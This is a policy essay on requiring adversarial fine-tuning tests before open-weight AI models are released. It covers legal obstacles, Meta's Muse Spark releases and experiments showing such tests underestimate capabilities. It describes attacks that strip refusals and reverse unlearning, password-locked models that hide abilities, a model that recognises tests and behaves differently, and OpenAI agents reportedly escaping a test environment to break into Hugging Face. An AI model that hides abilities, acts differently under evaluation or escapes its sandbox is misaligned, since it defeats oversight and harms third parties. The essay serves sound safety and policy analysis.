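Subsidies could replace the legal duty. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. An adversarial fine-tuning test could be one of those standards. A developer that declined the test would lose the money but could still publish, so the scheme would give a company that didn't need the money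 no reason to take the test.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

In the United States, making the test a condition of release could also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts presume that prior restraints, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of penalising them afterwards, are unconstitutional. If publishing weights is a form of speech, a rule that forbids it until a regulator approves the test results would probably be a prior restraint.

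The free-speech argument goes back to a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused permission under its export rules. A district court and then an appeals panel sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts have adopted its reasoning. In 2001, one of them accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

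In 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla and others used these cases to warn NTIA that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He points out that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine, and even an expert can't read billions of them. He allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. Even then, he thinks the government would win if it had an important aim other than suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

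Other lawyers think weights have a stronger claim. A separate analysis in Lawfare describes language models as models of "pure speech". Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the opposite view of model output. If ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so the answer is hard to understand as a message from one human to another. But the article accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

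The type of test might affect how a court rules. If a government blocked the release of a model because of its answers about viruses, opponents could call this a restriction based on content, which courts treat with particular suspicion. That argument would be harder to make if the government blocked a model for its ability to break into computer networks on its own.

How far the Constitution limits the licensing of AI models is unsettled. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) finds that it significantly constrains licensing proposals, but the publisher presents the analysis only as a starting point. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

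In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to block a film had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. A testing law could include similar protections. The developer would submit its results and could publish after a fixed number of days unless the government persuaded a judge that the model was too dangerous. Such a law would probably be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that let a regulator delay approval indefinitely. It would also require the government to judge the results quickly and to prove that the model was dangerous, when the developer might otherwise have had to prove that it was safe.

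None of this would prevent the European Union or China from making the test a condition of release. Even in the United States, a duty only to test would restrict speech less than a duty to withhold, provided the developer could still release the model regardless of the results. A duty to publish the results would raise the separate constitutional question of when the government may compel a company to speak.

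### Chinese models and copies that spread

Hedlin observes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An American law that stopped Meta from publishing an untested model would not stop a company in Beijing from publishing one. MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, a reporter, who says that people share weights around the world within minutes of publication. A ban would then bind only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad could still download the weights.

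MacCarthy gives the fullest reply to this objection. He would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market for all models, open or closed, foreign or domestic. The government would ban any model that failed its review, and the ban would bind companies that host weights or rent out computers. He argues that attackers would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares the objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break the law.

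His argument is convincing for ordinary businesses, since few would build a product on a model that their cloud provider was forbidden to run. But he overstates how much an attacker needs these services. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a memory stick and runs on one high-end chip, so people could share it directly, as they share pirated films despite copyright law, and run it on their own machines. A ban on hosts would have more effect on the largest models, because they need many chips at once and most attackers would have to rent those chips. Even then, the cloud company would have to find out which model a customer was running.

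Export controls, another way to restrict models, have similar limits. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". He begins with the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order took effect at once because one company controlled all access, but nobody could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded.

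Tech Policy Press reported in July that American export rules have left out open-weight models because nobody can contain them after publication. If the government extended the rules to these models, developers would have to check who their users were. Just Security concludes that this would destroy open access and do little about misuse in the United States.

A fine-tuning test before publication avoids part of this problem because it applies while the developer still has the only copy. American law can require the test of American developers directly. It can only make publishing without a test less attractive to Chinese developers, and how well that works depends on how much they want American customers. A company that sells hosted access or hopes American firms will build on its model could lose business by skipping the test, but one that gives its weights away to gain influence elsewhere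 may not care.

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign companies and servers, and he sees cooperation with China as the remedy. He thinks a condition on market access would give Washington bargaining power that it gives up by exempting open models from review. Hedlin expects more from releasing American open-weight models. He argues that if both countries released open-weight frontier models, they could accept the same safety standards on comparable terms, whereas China might see a proposal from a country without such models as an attempt to cripple its industry. Both countries could start from the worst-case fine-tuning test, since Z.AI has already endorsed it in its framework with Concordia AI.

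## The case that a passed test should not be enough

Some people who worry about open-weight models think a rule requiring the test could be too permissive. If developers may publish any model that passes, they could publish one that becomes dangerous after outsiders work on it with more time, more money or better methods than the testers had.

Testers can prove that a model can be fine-tuned past a capability threshold by doing it. If they fall short, they have shown only that their own attempts failed, as David Krueger told Canadian legislators.

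### Why the score is a lower bound

A test's score is the best result among the methods the testers tried, so it is a lower bound on what is possible. Let C(b, t) be the highest capability anyone could reach with budget b by time t after release. If the testers have budget b₀ and finish before release, their score M is at most C(b₀, 0), unless measurement noise inflates it.

Now take an attacker with a larger budget, b₁, who works on the model until time t. The shortfall of the test is C(b₁, t) − M, and it has three parts:

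- Untried methods, C(b₀, 0) − M, are what the testers could have achieved with the same money but didn't. Wallace and colleagues named several for gpt-oss, such as further training on raw text.
- Larger budgets, C(b₁, 0) − C(b₀, 0), are what the attacker's extra money buys on the day of release.
- Later techniques, C(b₁, t) − C(b₁, 0), are what people gain afterwards from better training methods, better scaffolds and cheaper chips.

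Suppose a developer measures a model's dangerous biology skills on a 100-point test, and the law forbids publishing a model that scores 60 or more. The developer spends $1 million on fine-tuning and the model scores 50, so it passes by ten points. Nobody could know the other scores in this invented example at the time.

| Result | Notation | Score | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's test | M | 50 | |
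| The best possible with $1 million at release | C($1m, 0) | 54 | 4 |
| The best possible with $5 million at release | C($5m, 0) | 57 | 3 |
| The best possible with $5 million after 18 months | C($5m, 18) | 62 | 5 |

Each part of the shortfall is five points or less, but the parts add up to twelve, which puts the model two points over the limit. The decision to publish would have looked sound for some time, because even a group with $5 million could at first have reached only 57. By the time anyone reached 62, the developer would have had no way to recall the weights.

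Once one group posts its modified copy of a model, everyone else can use it. The risk therefore depends on the budget of the best-funded group willing to share its results, which could be far larger than a typical attacker's.

If nobody who wants to misuse a model can match the money and training software that a company like OpenAI gives its testers, the testers' advantage offsets some of what they missed.

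### From a pass to a permission

Wallace and colleagues treated the gpt-oss scores as only one factor in the release decision, and METR reviewed the method but not whether the weights should be released. If the law made passing a condition of release, the same kind of score would determine whether the developer could publish. A developer that passed and faced an impatient competitor would have little reason to wait, even if its own researchers thought they had missed something. It could also cite the pass to customers and courts as evidence that it had been careful.

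### Meta and Muse Spark

Meta's decisions about its Muse Spark models show how a company might weigh these limits, although its motives were probably mixed. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). The following April, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, although it had published the weights of its earlier Llama models. In *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Constellation Research interprets this as part of an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

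Meta's safety findings would have made an open release hard to justify anyway. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of 28 April, the model without safeguards probably reached the company's "high risk" category in chemistry and biology. Safeguards lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", the level Meta required for release. These safeguards included refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent malicious users, and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. Only the refusals would have remained in a downloaded copy, and fine-tuning can remove those.

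Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that "no evaluation is exhaustive", so the company also monitors live traffic for problems its tests missed. It can't do this for a model that someone runs at home.

A test can also miss something because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously observed. Meta found evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. But Meta conceded that it could not rule out a model sophisticated enough to make its own results look credible.

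#### The October release

In August, Meta said it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. That version was Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta published its weights on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

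Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and said the model met its framework's thresholds for release. Meta did not mention adversarial fine-tuning in the announcement, though it recommended software for training the model further. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

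Meta didn't explain in its announcement why the risk was now acceptable. Someone who removes the refusals from Muse Spark Open gets a newer relative of a model that Meta had rated "high risk" without safeguards. Meta may have removed hazardous knowledge from the open version, or it may have concluded that the release added little to what was already available. The April results offer some support for the second explanation. Meta had tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on the obstacles that chemical and biological attackers face, and the strongest open-weight model equalled or beat Muse Spark in two of the three areas.

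Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say in September whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

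Meta thus seems to publish models a step behind its best. This gives outsiders less to work with than its best model would, but it has the same weakness as any moving baseline, because the model Meta considers safe to publish improves along with its best one.

### Brockman's warning

In his August 2026 post *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about the effect of open-weight models on computer security. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun offering its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Since then, he wrote, other companies had released open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cyber skills. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His post linked to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without naming it in the text.

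Brockman's warning was mainly about how little time defenders have to fix their systems, which a test score doesn't measure. But he was also writing after agents from his own company, OpenAI, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems, using previously unknown software flaws and leaked passwords. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that he acknowledged the company had misjudged what its models could do. Other developers can make the same mistake, since even OpenAI, which has the best-known adversarial fine-tuning test, made it.

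Brockman has an interest here, since OpenAI sells access to closed models that compete with open ones, and some evidence goes against his view. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat, and cites a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the American and British AI safety institutes. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running its own code on the target system, in any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. This result is reassuring about K3 as tested, but it is only a lower bound on what a retrained copy could do.

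### Releasing in stages or tiers

People who doubt that a passed test is enough usually propose something between full publication and a permanent ban. In a staged release, the developer gives more people access over time. In a tiered release, the developer gives different people different levels of access depending on the risk, and some models may never reach the most open tier.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels argue for tiered release. They would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, so failing to find danger would not be enough. They also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. They propose both limiting release and investing in society's ability to monitor and respond to misuse.

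Such a system needs to actually control access, because a licence alone does little to prevent prohibited uses. According to the same paper, Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though their licences prohibited it.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for about two weeks.

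A waiting period before the weights are published gives more people time to look for methods that the developer missed. It works best if some of them can fine-tune the model, because people who can only send prompts to a hosted copy won't discover what retraining would do. During a long wait, people may also develop some new techniques while the developer can still act on them. Two weeks is too short for much of that, and however long the wait, the published model will still be exposed to techniques invented later.

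Competition limits how much delaying a release can achieve. In August, the UK's AI institute found that the most capable open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that gap holds, a leading company that keeps its weights private can expect someone else to publish a comparable model within about half a year. Defenders could still use those months to fix their software. Permanent tiers would also make researchers and small companies depend on a developer's permission to study or adapt its best models.

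### A safety margin, and a test that misses some

Supporters of a legal test can accept that a score is a lower bound and build a safety margin into the rule, as the European Code of Practice already does. If T is the threshold and m the margin, a developer could publish only when

M + m < T

In the invented example, a margin of 15 points would have blocked the model, because 50 plus 15 exceeds 60. But the same margin would also block harmless models, such as one that scored 48 and could never be pushed beyond 52.

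Supporters can also reply that an imperfect test is better than none. If developers were about to publish ten dangerous models and the test caught six, the rule would prevent six dangerous releases. The rule would do more harm than good only if passing the test led developers to publish more than six dangerous models they would otherwise have withheld, or if the rule led governments to neglect other defences.

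The first of these seems unlikely under an ordinary precondition, because a developer whose model passes can still keep the weights private. Meta, for example, could keep Muse Wonder closed whatever it scored. The danger is greater under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, in which companies would commit in advance to publishing capable models that pass an evaluation.

The dispute then depends on how large the shortfall is in practice. If it is usually two or three points, a five-point margin would cover it and block few harmless models. If it is often 30 points, a sufficient margin would block most capable models, and legislators would have a stronger reason to prefer tiers.

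Variation in how far tests fall short matters too. If every test underestimated a model's capability by about 20 points, a regulator could lower the threshold by 20. But if most results were two points too low and one in ten was 40 points too low, a small reduction would let the worst cases through and a large one would block many harmless models. The gains from further training vary a great deal. OpenAI's fine-tuning barely changed gpt-oss's cybersecurity scores, but when Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3, the score on one test of exploiting software rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent.

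## Experiments on how much a developer's test can miss

Researchers have measured parts of this shortfall under controlled conditions, mostly on models much smaller than those developers now release. Some built models whose full ability they knew and checked whether a test could find it. Others repeated a published test with small changes, or compared what several attacks could get out of the same model. The shortfalls they found ranged from almost nothing to nearly 40 percentage points.

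### Models with a hidden ability

A tester usually can't tell how far a score falls below the model's best, because the best is unknown. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by deliberately hiding an ability. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, so the score with the password was the known ceiling. Then they fine-tuned each model without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of problems without the password and 60 per cent with it. If fine-tuning raises the first figure to 50 per cent, the test has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points.

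The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and explaining what is wrong with code. Where the answers were long, a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also restored ability in the others, so the examples didn't have to cover the whole subject.

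A test that uses few resources can reveal nearly all of an ability the model already has, if the tester has good examples. But when the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the fine-tuned model did better than Llama but often stayed far below what it was capable of, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model, and they think their result weakens the evidence from that test. Human examples would have the same problem if a model became better at a dangerous task than the people writing the examples.

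A tester without examples can use reinforcement learning, which needs only a grader. In the experiments, this method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising code. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced too few correct solutions for the grader to reward. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning when it tested gpt-oss, so its cybersecurity training could have missed skills that the model had but almost never used.

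A password lock is simple and may be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in a real model. In a side experiment, tiny models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that got it afterwards. The experiments did not test what a model gains from tools or from long training on new material. They show how well fine-tuning recovers abilities already in the weights, and the models used are now several generations old.

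### Running the same test again

A developer that reports a pass is claiming that it attacked its model and the dangerous ability stayed low. Researchers who design protections against fine-tuning make the same kind of claim, and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) checked two such claims. The makers of RepNoise had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. The makers of TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) had tried 28 attacks of up to 5,000 training steps and reported that their model withstood most of them.

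Qi and colleagues reran some of the attacks five times each with the published models, code and settings, changing only the random order of the training examples. At two of the three settings they tried on RepNoise, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

TAR's developers had tested it on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could bear on weapons, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third brought the model's score to about 45 per cent. In the reruns, the model scored above 60 per cent after the best run of each attack, close to its score before TAR was applied.

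The makers had reported their results accurately, and their figures fell within the range of the reruns. They had simply drawn one result each from a wide spread. Let q be the chance that a single run exposes the danger. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is then

(1 − q)^n

If the chance q that a run reveals the danger is 30 per cent, one run misses it 70 per cent of the time, while five independent runs all miss it only 17 per cent of the time. A developer that wants to publish therefore has a reason to stop after one reassuring run. Averaging the results of several runs wouldn't fix this, because an attacker needs only one success and an average hides it.

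Other small choices mattered, such as which software ran the training. With an early version of TAR, Qi and colleagues raised the model's score from the level of guessing to above 45 per cent without training it, by putting the same questions in a different format and reading its full written answers. Fine-tuning on harmless material also brought back much of the supposedly removed knowledge, so TAR had apparently hidden it without erasing it. A developer that says it has removed hazardous knowledge from an open-weight model may only have made the model score badly on one version of a test.

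Qi and colleagues want anyone who claims that a protection is durable to state which attacks the claim covers, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer learns much more from this than from the word "burglar-proof", and lawmakers could ask developers to report a pass in the same form.

### Searching for the strongest attack

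Repeating an attack helps only if the attack is good. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for good attacks in *TamperBench*. They used nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special protection. A program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, for a total of more than 7,500 attempts.

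Researchers scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Attacks within that limit could still push all 21 models above 0.74.

The limit on lost ability was necessary because, without it, the search sometimes selected attacks that severely damaged the model. The most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59 to 18 per cent on the general test. Such a model complies with every request but is probably of little use to an attacker. OpenAI guarded against a related error by checking that gpt-oss kept its science scores after its refusals were removed.

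One attack was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models, but a developer that ran only that attack would have understated the risk for the other seven. The error would often have been small, since the three leading attacks averaged 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81.

The attacker's assumed effort made a far bigger difference. Hossain and colleagues also tried a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps on mostly harmless data. It raised the score of an unprotected Qwen3-8B to 0.56, but the same model with a protection called Booster, tuned to resist this attack, reached only 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the protected model scored at least 0.82. It would therefore pass a legal test based on the weak attack but fail one based on the full-strength attack.

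Larger models did not seem to resist attack better. In a shorter search, one attack pushed Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B to 0.93, somewhat higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives. But these scores mainly concern refusals and how willing and convincing a model is, so a high score doesn't show that its answers would help anyone build a weapon.

### Whether one attack predicts another

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured what a developer would miss by testing only with prompts, perhaps to save money. They started from one Llama model with 8 billion parameters and applied eight methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous biology. They saved copies at several stages and added one published model, for 65 models in all. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five that used prompts and six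 that changed the weights or internal signals.

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores in per cent for the original model and for the best copy from five of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
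| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

A tester who used only prompts would have scored the model with representation rerouting at 28 per cent, barely better than guessing, but tampering raised its score to 66 per cent. The fine-tuning attacks needed very little training, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples each.

Che and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning attacks could also predict how well prompt attacks the tester has never seen would work. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. AISI then ran a proprietary attack whose details most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

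A fine-tuning score is therefore usually a cautious estimate of how well later adversarial prompts will work, at least for models derived from this one Llama model. This is very useful for closed models. Developers of open-weight models also need to forecast other people's fine-tuning, and the experiment is less encouraging for that purpose because the success of different fine-tuning attacks varied a lot from model to model.

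TAR looked like the most robust of the eight methods when Che and colleagues attacked it with at most 16 steps and reached 36 per cent, though it had also badly damaged the model's fluency. Qi and colleagues used 1,000 steps on a model with the same kind of protection, though perhaps not the same copy, and reached more than 60 per cent. Both teams were trying to break the protection, but a tester who stopped at 16 steps would have underestimated by about 25 points what an attack with a still modest budget could achieve.

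*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the opposite complaint, that researchers now focus too much on fine-tuning. Someone who runs a model at home can also manipulate its prompts or its internal signals, much more cheaply and without any training. The few models on which prompts worked better than fine-tuning support this point. A developer that already has a fine-tuned copy can add these attacks for little extra money.

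### What $36 of computing added

Refusal removal and reversed unlearning both bring out what was already in the model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much someone could improve a model's hacking ability with eight chip-hours of computing, which cost less than $36. They allowed no help from a stronger model or a human expert, which would have obscured how much of the risk came from the model itself.

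The experiment tested a 32-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family on 36 capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The model initially solved an average of 58 per cent of them in a single attempt. Within the budget, the best approach raised this success rate by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to above 81 per cent, or from roughly 21 puzzles to 29. With so few puzzles, each one accounts for almost three percentage points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

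The best approach was to have the model revise its own instructions after each failure and try again, with no fine-tuning. Allowing more attempts, or longer ones, also helped a lot. Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful solutions made it better at new puzzles, but longer training made its attempts more alike and worsened its results when it had many tries.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, yet its fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score on professional puzzles by less than the margin of error. Part of the contrast with Wei and colleagues' results comes from the scoring. Wei and colleagues compared the success rate of a single attempt before training with best results that allowed several attempts. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if gpt-oss succeeded at least once in twelve attempts, both before and after training, so the starting score already included most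 of what an attacker gains by retrying.

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily before release, while the Qwen model was an ordinary coding assistant in a standard scaffold and so had far more room for improvement.

The difficulty of the puzzles also affects how much retries, feedback and practice help. They help most with puzzles that a model nearly solves, and a model that solves 58 per cent of a set probably comes close on many of the rest. OpenAI's final test used professional puzzles, and if one of these needs a skill that the model lacks, practice on easier puzzles may never teach it.

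An attacker's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's capabilities will improve. Spending $36 on a lightly trained model may improve it more than spending $1 million on one whose developer has already spent heavily on the same skills. This could be a problem for a law that exempts smaller developers, because their models may have the most to gain, even if they start from a lower level.

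Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. None of the seven earlier evaluations they compared, including those that OpenAI published for o3 and Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, let the model revise its instructions, train on its own successes or redesign its scaffold. Their recommendation matters less for attacks on live systems, where repeated failures get noticed.

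### Models that never learned the material

Removing a model's refusals takes little effort because the knowledge is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that knowledge is kept out of the training data. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they first filtered out text related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in the models' other abilities.

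They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with protections added after the main training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those later protections but did not affect the filtered models, which suggests the filter had kept the knowledge out.

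The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $68, while $1 million would buy 500,000 chip-hours, roughly 15,000 times as much. The attack text also amounted to less than a thousandth of the models' original training text. The experiment shows that filtering defeats a cheap attack, but it is still unknown whether filtering would defeat the attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

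#### When someone supplies the text

Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking, a protection that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, made it harder for the models to use the abstract. But no protection in the study, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

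A developer that tests only what a filtered model can recall could therefore report a low score that would rise once a user attaches some documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that if dangerous text is easy to find, a person can read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for a capable model that could combine hundreds of papers and explain them to a novice, which the small models they tested could not have done.

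#### A score that is too high

O'Brien and colleagues also found that WMDP-Bio can overstate what a model knows. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent without knowing any biology. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models had failed to guess from the answer options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

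The earlier experiments used ordinary versions of the test, so TAR's 36 per cent after a few steps of fine-tuning may not reflect any recovered knowledge. A model could reach that score by learning to guess better. The scores above 60 are much harder to explain that way. A developer using the ordinary questions could also withhold a model because of knowledge it doesn't have.

#### Why filtering seemed to do nothing for gpt-oss

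Halving several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training text made no visible difference to its scores. This may be because scientific texts repeat each other, so a model trained on half of them can still learn most of what they contain. Casper and colleagues think such results may depend on the details of the filtering, which developers seldom publish. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They consider its value an open question for hacking, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge.

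### The parts that still lack a number

Most of these experiments measured how much a test misses when testers try too few attacks, runs or settings. The tests missed a lot, but testers could have avoided many of these misses with little extra work. A legal rule could reduce these misses by requiring that work, which would block fewer harmless models than a wider safety margin would.

The evidence on larger budgets is much thinner. The comparison between 16 and 1,000 steps on TAR shows that more effort can matter a great deal, but both attacks were small. Wallace and colleagues had the means for a large attack, but they plotted a biology score against training steps rather than cost. None of these experiments measured how one model's dangerous abilities change as spending on fine-tuning rises from, say, $1,000 to $1 million. A regulator would need that information to decide how much a developer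 must spend on testing. The largest model in the academic experiments had 70 billion parameters, compared with 816 billion for Muse Spark Open, and it was subjected to only one kind of attack.

These experiments do not measure how much a test misses when attackers use techniques developed after it. The reruns of TAR and RepNoise came after the original papers, but they succeeded with methods that already existed at the time of those papers. They are therefore evidence of incomplete testing and provide little information about how fast attacks improve.

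AI help with fine-tuning could speed this up. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once a bad actor has a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance can mostly just make the attack harder. The closest thing to a test of this is the Princeton-led hacking experiment, in which the Qwen model redesigned its own scaffold and found a version that solved more puzzles. Improving a scaffold is a much smaller job than planning a training run, collecting the data and judging the results. But OpenAI's threat model assumes that few people have this expertise, and if an AI agent can supply it, many more people could carry out the attack.

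Researchers could measure both missing parts, the effect of larger attack budgets and the effect of later advances, with one long experiment. They would take a published model, attack it with budgets that rise tenfold each time, and repeat the series every six months with the tools available at the time. Since the weights would stay the same, any rise in the best score at a fixed budget would come from better techniques or cheaper computing.

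## What happened after real models were released

Judging how well a developer's test predicts later events requires comparing the score the developer reached by attacking the model before release with the best score anyone has reached with it since. OpenAI published the first score for gpt-oss, but there is little evidence about the second. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, published no forecast of what further training could do to the model, but then did the training itself and reported the results.

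### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, about two months later. Both were built from the same base model, which is the model produced by the first long round of training on text. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card (2026), all of GLM-5.3's gains came from later training. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest model in the academic experiments on fine-tuning attacks.

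The scores below are Z.ai's own. The last column, calculated from them, shows the factor by which the odds of success rose. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the test that the model got right.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and trigger them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
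| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Turn software flaws into working attacks | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | The same, with much harder tasks | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 |

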